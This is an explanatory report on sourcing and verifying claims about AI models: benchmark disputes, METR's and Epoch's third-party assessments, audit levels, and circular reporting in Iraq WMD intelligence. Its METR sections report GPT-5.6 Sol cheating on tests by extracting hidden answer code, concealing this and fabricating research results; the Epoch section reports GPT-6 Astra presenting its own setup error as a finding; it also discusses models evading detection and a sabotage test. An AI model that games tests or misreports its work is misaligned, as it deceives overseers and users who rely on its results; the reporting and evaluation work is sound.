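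Some of their disagreement is about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. In the published paper, 8.9% of the data goes to fully open-source models and 29.7% to open-weight models, for a total of 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by an AI, not by human voters. Rankings on Arena and ArenaHard correlate very closely, but training that raises a model's score on one may not raise it as much on the other.

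### Claude Fable 5 and its substitute

The disputes over o3 and Llama 4 were partly about which version of a model someone had tested. Testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had to decide what counted as the model, because its safeguards block some requests and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer those instead.

Artificial Analysis included the substitute model's answers and placed Fable 5 first on its index, with a score of 64.9. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5's standing fell significantly where testers scored refusals as failures or evaluated the two models separately. These are all third-party evaluations, and the testers could disagree without any of them making a mistake.

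Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives both kinds of score for the next version, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as substitutes. Counting tasks where a substitute helped as failures lowers Fable 5.1's overall index only from 67.9% to 66.9%. On SRE Bench, where substitutes helped with 195 of 262 tasks, the score falls from 22.9% (60 tasks solved) to 10.7% (28 tasks). Fable 5.1 therefore solved 42% of the 67 tasks it handled alone.

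A comparison site could print any of the three figures as the SRE Bench score. The 22.9% is relevant to customers who have the substitutes switched on, and the 10.7% to those who have them off. The 42%, from tasks that triggered no safeguard, is the closest measure of Fable 5.1's own ability, though those tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest.

The product can also change after the test. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the re-released Fable 5 scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software benchmark, about 10 points lower than at its June debut. Anthropic had added a new cybersecurity filter, which blocked more harmless coding requests and sent them to Opus 4.8. The June score was presumably an accurate outside measurement, but anyone who repeated it without its date was soon describing a product that customers could no longer get.

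### Correcting FrontierMath

A matched pair cannot expose a flaw in the questions, and by 2026 FrontierMath turned out to have a great many. On 11 May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked them, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%:

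| | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 (hardest) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the old version | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Problems in the new version | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, and Epoch had run many models on them. More runs could not fix errors in the answer key, because a model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong answer in the key lost the point no matter who ran the test. Even if OpenAI and Epoch had reported the same score for o3 in 2025, that would not have been evidence that the key was right. Epoch found the errors by inspecting the problems.

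Correcting errors in FrontierMath raised all the models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar, according to Epoch's posts as collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores were therefore a reasonable guide to which model was better, but they understated how much mathematics the models could do and how close they were to solving the whole set.

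FrontierMath's errors are unusually well documented because Epoch looked for them and published what it found. Other benchmarks may be no better. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Epoch had reviewed another batch of benchmarks. Epoch graded one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to grade four others.

The remedy for leaked questions is to write new ones of the same kind. *Why the Leaderboard Lies*, a guide for people who read benchmark scores, describes a 2024 study, GSM1k, in which researchers wrote new school-level arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some families of models scored up to 13% lower on the new problems, a drop that re-running the public set would not have shown, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of having memorised the old ones.

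### Testing models on Epoch's own work

Buyers can't tell from new questions of the same type how well a model will do work that is unlike a benchmark. Epoch AI has tried to measure this by giving models work done by its own staff. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Mantell and Stewart explain that each model had about as much context as a new employee, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt per task without help.

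Epoch scored the models' work against a list of requirements it would apply to an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would still have rejected work with that score or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on text length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

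In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* on a test of those two newer versions and four other models. None of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Eleven tasks are too few to rank models finely. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of, say, 25 points across tasks, the standard error of their average difference would be about 7.5 points. One of October's joint leaders could then be 10 points better than the other and still appear level with it. Epoch's staff also judged the work by their own standards, and another employer might value different things.

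The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks that models can do makes the average lower than it would be across all of Epoch's work.

Even so, a buyer who wants to use a model for research work would learn more from these tests than from another re-run of a familiar benchmark. A re-run might confirm the developer's score exactly without showing whether the model's work would be good enough to use. The leading models were on sale, so Epoch could run the tests without anything else from Anthropic or OpenAI, and neither company chose the tasks.

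## Assessments that depend on the developer's cooperation

Epoch AI could test Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its own work because both models were commercially available. An outsider who wants to examine a model before its release, or to learn how a company uses its models internally, needs the company's help. Such assessments can produce evidence that nobody else has, but the assessors take some of their premises from the company.

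### What the developer controls

The developer chooses which version of the model to supply. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably with fewer safeguards. Testers who can use a model only through an API, a connection for sending it requests, cannot normally confirm that customers will get the same model, and in the case of o3, customers got a different one.

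The developer also decides how long the testers have and what they see. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and ran a few tests. It relied mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal copy of that report. Reviewers who see only the developer's report can spot flaws in its reasoning much more easily than facts it leaves out.

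Evaluators cannot check some premises about training by testing the model. In November 2025 METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk step up from GPT-5, partly on the premise that there had been no "risk-critical changes" to its architecture or training incentives. METR could measure how long a task the model could handle, but not the incentives in its training. For GPT-5, OpenAI had filled in an "assurance checklist". METR said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that the answers had increased its confidence in its own measurements, but that increase was justified only if the answers were correct.

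Money is another possible source of pressure, as it is for credit rating agencies that take fees from the companies they rate. METR is funded by donations. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for these assessments, but that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it model access and tokens (credits for using the models). METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company that disliked METR's findings could also decline to work with it again.

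Finally, the developer may have the right to edit, redact or block what the assessor writes.

### Testing GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. But Sol often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same supporting software, and the estimate came to depend on how METR scored it:

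| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, citing benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From this it inferred that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The conclusion may well be right, but it rests partly on OpenAI's reports about its own model because METR's measurement was too uncertain to establish it.

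METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught Sol cheating and concealing things and had told METR about it, because this suggested that OpenAI would probably catch worse tendencies too. But METR acknowledged that a model that had learned to evade detection would also produce fewer incidents, so METR would become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. It said that checking for evasion would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which assessors don't get in a traditional pre-release test.

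### Reviewing Anthropic's case for low risk

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that five employees did not initially answer "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that no participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

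Anthropic also gave METR the survey questions, which mattered more. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. METR thought the survey's wording might also have nudged people towards reassuring answers. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard to change their minds, but it had seen only summaries of those conversations.

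METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but for different reasons. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. A reader told only that METR agreed with Anthropic could easily think that METR had endorsed the survey.

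Private correspondence can also reveal errors in published results. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that Opus 4.6 acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had published a high score for the model on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. It then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the true performance was probably lower. The correction made the model look slightly safer but made METR slightly more suspicious of Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's first draft, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones.

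### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

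METR estimated how much faster Anthropic is improving its models, but much of the data came from Anthropic. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

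METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In public, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace, and Benzinga (2026) repeated this with attribution. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

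METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Nobody could have learned from the public sentence how close the estimate was to two, however often it was repeated.

### Evaluations without the developer

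METR labels each of its model evaluations either "Partnership" or "No company involvement". It gave the second label to its June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which it could test without permission because their weights are open.

Once a closed model is on sale, testers can also evaluate it without the developer's cooperation, as Epoch AI did. They then have to trust the developer about very little beyond which model they are paying for. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used METR's tests of public models to study skills relevant to AI research, and concluded that these skills were also getting harder to measure. But tests of public models reveal little about unreleased models, training, or how a company uses AI internally.

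The table sorts the main conclusions by how the assessor reached them. "Measured" means the assessor ran a test, "inspected" means it examined the developer's data or reasoning, and "accepted" means it relied on the developer's word.

| Conclusion | Main evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol cheats unusually often | METR's own tests | measured |
| GPT-5.6 Sol is not far ahead of other leading models | OpenAI's scores and the long-term trend | partly accepted |
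| Anthropic's survey cannot establish that the risk is very low | survey questions and results | inspected |
| The risk from Opus 4.6 automating research is very low | METR's tests and months of public use | largely measured |
| There was no sign of strong pressure on surveyed staff | Anthropic's summaries of conversations | accepted |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before | Anthropic's internal data | inspected |
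| None of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for staff | Epoch AI's own tests | measured |

### System cards and press coverage

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published about two weeks after METR's evaluation, states that Sol did not reach OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a stronger claim than METR's, because High is a lower threshold than Critical and a model could be above High and still fit METR's conclusion. A reader who treats METR's evaluation as confirmation of OpenAI's statement would misread METR's conclusion, and might also miss that METR used OpenAI's scores to reach it.

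The press reported METR's main caveat about Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* called the performance figures barely usable, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explained how the scoring changed the result. The Decoder broadened one finding by describing Sol's cheating rate as the highest ever recorded among publicly tested models. METR had compared Sol only with models it had tested itself, using the same software. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledged in its system card that Sol cheated and fabricated research results, so the developer and the assessor agreed on this point.

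In its summary of the acceleration study, AP (2026) said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and credited "an independent monitoring group". METR's estimate covered only well-defined tasks, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR was independent in that it took no payment and reached its own conclusions, but readers could take the word to mean that METR had collected the data itself and could publish whatever it found.

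### Who controls the text

The terms of publication varied between METR's 2026 assessments:

| Assessment | Published | Developer's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk review | March | redact or veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| February risk report review | May | redact or veto | no redactions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation | June | review and approve | no changes to conclusions or tone |
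| Mythos 5.1 assessment | September | review and edit | METR approved the final text |
| Misalignment review | October | redact or veto | no redactions, minor changes |
| Acceleration assessment | November | redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A veto could bias the published record even if the developer never edited a review, because readers would see only the reviews it allowed. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout the two spring reviews that it was reviewing the reports, so people could have noticed if a review never appeared. METR said then it wanted to limit developers to redactions in future, and the terms it gave in November mention only redactions.

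By then, though, redactions mattered more, because METR had seen far more confidential material and had to leave much of it out. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had reported that, apart from noted exceptions, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Deeper access can therefore improve an assessor's judgement while leaving readers less able to check it.

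Readers of a redacted assessment must rely on METR's judgement, but that judgement is still better evidence than a copy of Anthropic's claims. Goldman's test for a second opinion was whether the person giving it would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. METR rejected the February survey as sufficient evidence and disputed Anthropic's position on the early-warning threshold, so it did not agree automatically. METR can also disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material.

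### Three functions of outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models, describes three uses for outside assessors in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. Assessors can repeat its tests, examine whether the tests measure the right thing, or review the whole argument from results to conclusion. METR's review of the February risk report was mainly of the last kind. Each method can miss problems. Someone who reviews only a test's design will miss mistakes in running it, and someone who reviews only documents learns how the developer intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice.

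For robustness, assessors choose their own methods or try to break the model's safeguards. The Forum gives METR's task suites as an example. This approach is usually the best protection against flaws in the developer's methods, but assessors may still depend on the developer for the model itself.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff, as when a biologist helps design a test for dangerous biological knowledge. This help can improve the test a great deal, but it is not an independent check of the result. If a developer reports only "working with outside experts", readers cannot tell whether the experts supplemented its testing or independently checked the results.

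### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Length | Evidence required | What auditors could still miss | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | usually a few weeks | API access to several versions, some confidential information, company statements | any deliberate concealment | feasible now |
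| AAL-2, moderate | months | partial access to models' internals, sample logs, computing records, safety documents, interviews across the company | sophisticated fraud, problems outside the sample | early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | several years | full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | extremely sophisticated deception | uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
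| AAL-4, very high | continuous | tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, several separate audit teams, surprise inspections | new evasion techniques, compromised hardware | uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The difference between the first two levels matters most to readers. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, while at AAL-2 they reproduce a sample of its tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR later spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, about as long as an AAL-2 audit takes, and conducted the interviews such an audit includes, but it focused on a single question.

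Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. Some of them have a stake in the proposal, since three work at METR and others at organisations that could also carry out audits.

### The dispute over limits

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Stolen model weights could be dangerous, and a detailed description of a safeguard could help someone get around it. The Forum also argues that few outside organisations have the necessary expertise and security, and that assessors should get only the information they need. Anthropic said its November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR considers it reasonable for companies to check reports for secrets. METR (2026) describes the organisation's own six levels of confidentiality,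 under which only the researchers directly involved may know about the most sensitive work.

Critics accept the need for secrecy but object to how much control companies have. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers, and suggest that AI auditors could work on company premises or on monitored devices. They want standard contracts so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and new ways to pay for audits. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets Anthropic's redactions but still treats METR's findings as important evidence. METR warns that the public should not rely on its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have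 blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information.

US lawmakers have proposed making access compulsory. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). A company could not shut these evaluators out over an unwelcome finding. They would still need to check the company's records against their own tests, and the public would benefit directly only if the evaluators could publish enough of their findings.

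## Circular reporting in intelligence work

Readers of METR's redacted assessment have to trust METR about evidence they cannot see. Intelligence analysts are often in the same position, because agencies hide their informants' identities to protect them. An analyst who doesn't know where two reports came from may think two people have confirmed a story when one person told it twice. This is circular reporting, in which several sources seem to agree but all trace back to one.

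The best public evidence on the problem comes from inquiries into prewar intelligence on Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, the US and British governments wrongly believed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The WMD Commission, appointed by the US president, explained what went wrong in its *Case Study* (2005). In Britain, Lord Butler's inquiry produced the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review. Both groups read secret files, so they could trace claims much further back than an outsider.

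### How one source comes to look like several

Governments share intelligence reports but often withhold the informant's identity. If two countries receive reports from the same person and then compare notes, each may think the other has confirmed its information. The WMD Commission called this "false corroboration". It said extensive sharing was one reason Western intelligence services had seemed so united about Iraq.

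The same thing can happen inside one government. CIA analysts usually could not tell whether a series of the agency's reports came from one informant or several. The president also received short daily articles, and the commission found that a steady run of them on one topic looked like mounting evidence even if they all relied on the same source. If an official asked a follow-up question, the answer often became another article, which made the topic look more important to everyone else.

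Caveats also tend to disappear in summaries. The National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) of October 2002, the US agencies' joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, stated twice that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It did not acknowledge until page 13 that the agencies knew less about the programme than they had before the 1991 Gulf War. Britain's public dossier left out the secret assessments' warnings about thin evidence, which Butler called a serious failing, although his committee found no deliberate distortion (PBS, 2004).

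### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about Iraq and uranium from Niger. The WMD Commission does not name the service, but journalists later identified it as Italy's. One report contained the purported verbatim text of an agreement to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium.

The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former US ambassador, to Niger in February 2002 to ask about the reported uranium sale to Iraq. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no such contract. The former prime minister also recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, and said he had let the matter drop because of UN sanctions. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions*, most analysts thought Wilson's account made the original reports more credible. The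 account was evidence against the sale, though it gave some evidence that Iraq had been interested in uranium.

On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of forged documents about the agreement. Someone who had read only the earlier reports could easily have taken the documents as confirmation. The CIA eventually concluded that the earlier reports came from the forgeries, because the supposedly exact text in those reports contained the same errors. The document describing the agreement cited an out-of-date law and mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

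State Department analysts doubted the documents from the start, but the CIA did not examine them closely for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies in early 2003, its staff immediately recognised them as forgeries. By then, President Bush had told Congress that the British government "has learned" that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. A listener who knew that US agencies had made a similar claim would have thought two governments agreed. Yet the CIA had said in October 2002 that it disagreed with the British on this point, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). Around the same time, the CIA suggested that a White House paper say Iraq had "sought uranium from Africa".

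The forgeries affected the various pieces of evidence differently:

| Evidence | What it seemed to support | Connection with the forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Three foreign reports to the CIA | a sale of 500 tons | the CIA concluded that they came from the forged documents |
| Documents from the Italian journalist | the same sale | forged |
| Wilson's trip | Iraqi interest in 1999, but no sale | separate |
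| US report of uranium in a warehouse in Benin | a shipment to Iraq | separate, but an officer who checked saw what looked like cotton |
| British intelligence | Iraqi attempts to buy uranium | separate, according to the Butler Review |

The officer visited the warehouse about a month after the report, but the Defense Department did not circulate the result until February 2003. Even after the forgeries came to light, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) cited the warehouse report and Wilson's trip as remaining corroboration. In June 2003, the CIA concluded that there was no longer enough other evidence to say that Iraq had pursued uranium abroad.

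The Committee of Privy Counsellors nevertheless found the British claim well-founded. All sides accepted that Iraqi officials had visited Niger in 1999, and Britain had intelligence from several sources that the purpose was to acquire uranium. The committee considered this credible because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports. It stressed that Britain had never claimed Iraq bought any. It also reasoned that the forged documents did not undermine the British assessment, because Britain did not have them when it made the assessment.

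That last argument is weak on its own, because the CIA didn't have the documents either when it accepted three reports that came from them. Britain's sources could also have drawn on the forgeries, perhaps through another country's intelligence service. Butler's committee could examine the underlying intelligence to find out, so its conclusion deserves some weight, but the public cannot check it. A British minister told Parliament in July 2003 that the information came from another government, and that Britain could not pass it on without that government's consent.

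The forged documents therefore leave no good evidence for the 500-ton sale, but they do not show that Iraq never asked about uranium.

### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that German intelligence handled him. The Germans questioned him and passed their accounts to the DIA, which circulated almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

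The Germans refused to let US officers question Curveball, at one point saying he spoke no English. An American who met him in May 2000 for a medical evaluation found that he spoke it very well and seemed to have a hangover. The DIA's staff considered themselves a "conduit" and relied on analysts to decide whether to believe him. The analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and they relied on the DIA for vetting it had not done.

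As the claim moved through the US government, officials became more certain of it:

| Date | Who made the claim | How they described the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | US agencies, in a special report | a "single source", which they could not confirm |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons analysts | a judgement that Iraq "continues to produce" biological agents |
| September 2002 | George Tenet, head of the CIA | "we know" Iraq has mobile production |
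| October 2002 | US agencies, in the NIE | "multiple sensitive sources" |
| February 2003 | Colin Powell, US secretary of state | an eyewitness account, "corroborated by other sources" |

The NIE also called Curveball "credible". The word apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but the WMD Commission pointed out that an ordinary reader would take it to mean that he was reliable.

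Curveball's reports also influenced conclusions about Iraq's chemical weapons. One analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's account changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Officials who saw both assessments could have thought that each supported the other, when much of the confidence in both came from the same source.

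Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The text in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* lists three people who supposedly supported Curveball:

| Powell's description | Reports on mobile laboratories | What the commission found |
|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness (Curveball) | almost 100 | he made it up |
| Civil engineer | 1 | he contradicted his own report in October 2003 |
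| Source "in a position to know" | 1 | the information did not come directly from him |
| Iraqi major who had defected | 1 | the DIA had warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |

Curveball supplied about 97% of these reports. The other three sources did not clearly copy him, and the CIA found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress (INC), the exile group that had introduced the major, was directing Curveball. This differs from the Niger case, where several reports came from one set of papers. Officials described one main source and three weak ones as four strong sources.

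The accounts may share an earlier origin. *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006) summarises a theory from the weapons researcher Milton Leitenberg. In 1998 the UN inspector Scott Ritter told Ahmed Chalabi, the INC's leader, of a suspicion that Iraq might have mobile laboratories. If the INC then suggested the idea to defectors, inspectors' guesses could have returned to Western governments as testimony. This speculative theory might explain the major's story, but it fits Curveball's less well.

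*The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019) reports that the major took part in a media event organised by the INC in March 2002, against the DIA's instructions. The DIA issued its warning about him two months later but did not withdraw his report, and analysts were using his information again by July. In the NIE, they cited it to a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted him as an unnamed defector, so a reader would have had trouble recognising him as the man in the DIA's warning.

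Some of the physical evidence was circular too. In December 2002 a CIA official listed reasons to believe Curveball, including that US contractors had replicated his design and "it works". Leitenberg's *Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* singles out this line as raising unresolved questions. The contractors had worked from the processes Curveball described, so their replica showed at most that such a laboratory could exist. After the invasion, US forces found two trailers, and Curveball said some of their parts resembled those he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

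Analysts had better evidence against him in satellite images, which showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. If the theory fit both a wall and a clear path, the images could not test it.

Some officials also assumed that somebody else had more evidence. The head of the CIA division that dealt with the Germans said a German representative had warned him over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator. He did not think this mattered much, because he could not imagine that Curveball was the main source. He and Tenet's deputy, John McLaughlin, later disagreed about whether the warning had reached McLaughlin.

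In the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, German officials said they had warned the US that Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone make them. But according to the commission, he did claim to have been present during a production run when an accident killed 12 people. The Germans had a reason to distance themselves after the war, so their account may be incomplete. Travel records showed that Curveball was outside Iraq at the time of the supposed accident. The CIA did not question him until March 2004, and it withdrew his reports that May.

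### Rules on sourcing

US intelligence agencies now have rules that could have exposed some of these problems. *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources. A companion directive from 2007, ICD 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, lists four tools for doing this: citations in the text, a list of references at the end, source descriptors and source summary statements.

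A source descriptor is a short account of what affects a source's quality, such as the person's access, motives and past reliability. A source summary statement covers the evidence as a whole and explains which sources matter most. An honest summary statement for the NIE's claim about mobile laboratories would have disclosed that nearly all the reports came from one man, whom US officers had not been able to question.

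These rules are less useful when a foreign partner withholds the informant's identity. Analysts in two countries could each write an accurate descriptor without realising they were describing the same person. Even a good description does not guarantee that the source is truthful.

Withdrawing bad reports is a separate problem. McLaughlin (2005) argued that anyone who heard that Curveball might be a fabricator should have issued a formal notice and withdrawn some or all of his reports. In the major's case, the DIA had issued a notice but had not attached it to his original report, so analysts had to remember it. A DIA official who knew about the notice attended two meetings to check Powell's speech, but did not realise that some of the information came from the major. The DIA has since begun reissuing such reports with the warning attached.

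### Grading the source and the report separately

Many military and police organisations grade a source and its information separately. In the common NATO version, a letter from A (reliable) to E (unreliable) rates the source, and a number from 1 (confirmed) to 5 (improbable) rates the information. F and 6 mean that the analyst cannot judge. A usually reliable informant with a doubtful story might get B4.

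Separate grades could have prevented the confusion over the word "credible". Curveball might have received F for reliability, because the US could not vet him, and 2 or 3 for information, because his story seemed plausible. But the top grade for information, 1, requires confirmation from independent sources. If analysts do not realise that two reports share an origin, they may give a 1 to a claim that only one person has made.

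Daniel Irwin and David Mandel argued in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019) that the grades also use vague terms and come with little guidance on how to combine them. In *Meta-Informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy* (2023), they and their colleagues showed professional analysts pairs of grades and asked how likely the information was to be accurate. The more the two grades diverged, the less the analysts agreed with one another and the less consistent they were when they judged the same pair again. This is a problem because separate grading should help most when the grades conflict. But the study's two experiments had only about 25 analysts each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

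### What carries over to AI documentation

Most claims about AI models have a public origin. Anyone who repeats Ergo's score on AI SWE can name Amazon and link to its announcement without endangering an informant. A reader can follow that link in seconds, whereas the CIA waited four years to question Curveball. Running new tests on a model that is on sale is also much easier than searching a hostile country for a laboratory.

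Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to leave out the source of an ordinary benchmark score, though a better one when the evidence is confidential, like the internal data that METR reviewed at Anthropic. An assessor could still borrow the idea of a source descriptor for confidential evidence. Without publishing a figure, METR could say that it came from Anthropic's staff, why they were in a position to know it, and whether METR had checked it.

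The closest match to AI documentation is a newer intelligence standard, ICS 206-01, which covers public and commercial information. According to Pangea Research, the standard addresses data collected and repackaged by commercial providers, as well as analysts' use of AI tools. Scores from LLM Stats pose a similar problem for buyers, who cannot tell from the site's name who ran the test.

AI documentation needs a way to withdraw old claims. When Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, it could update its own pages but not every copy of the old scores elsewhere. A copy without a date or a link to the original is hard to correct. The US Director of National Intelligence can order intelligence agencies to follow a sourcing rule, but nobody has that authority over the many sites that republish AI scores.

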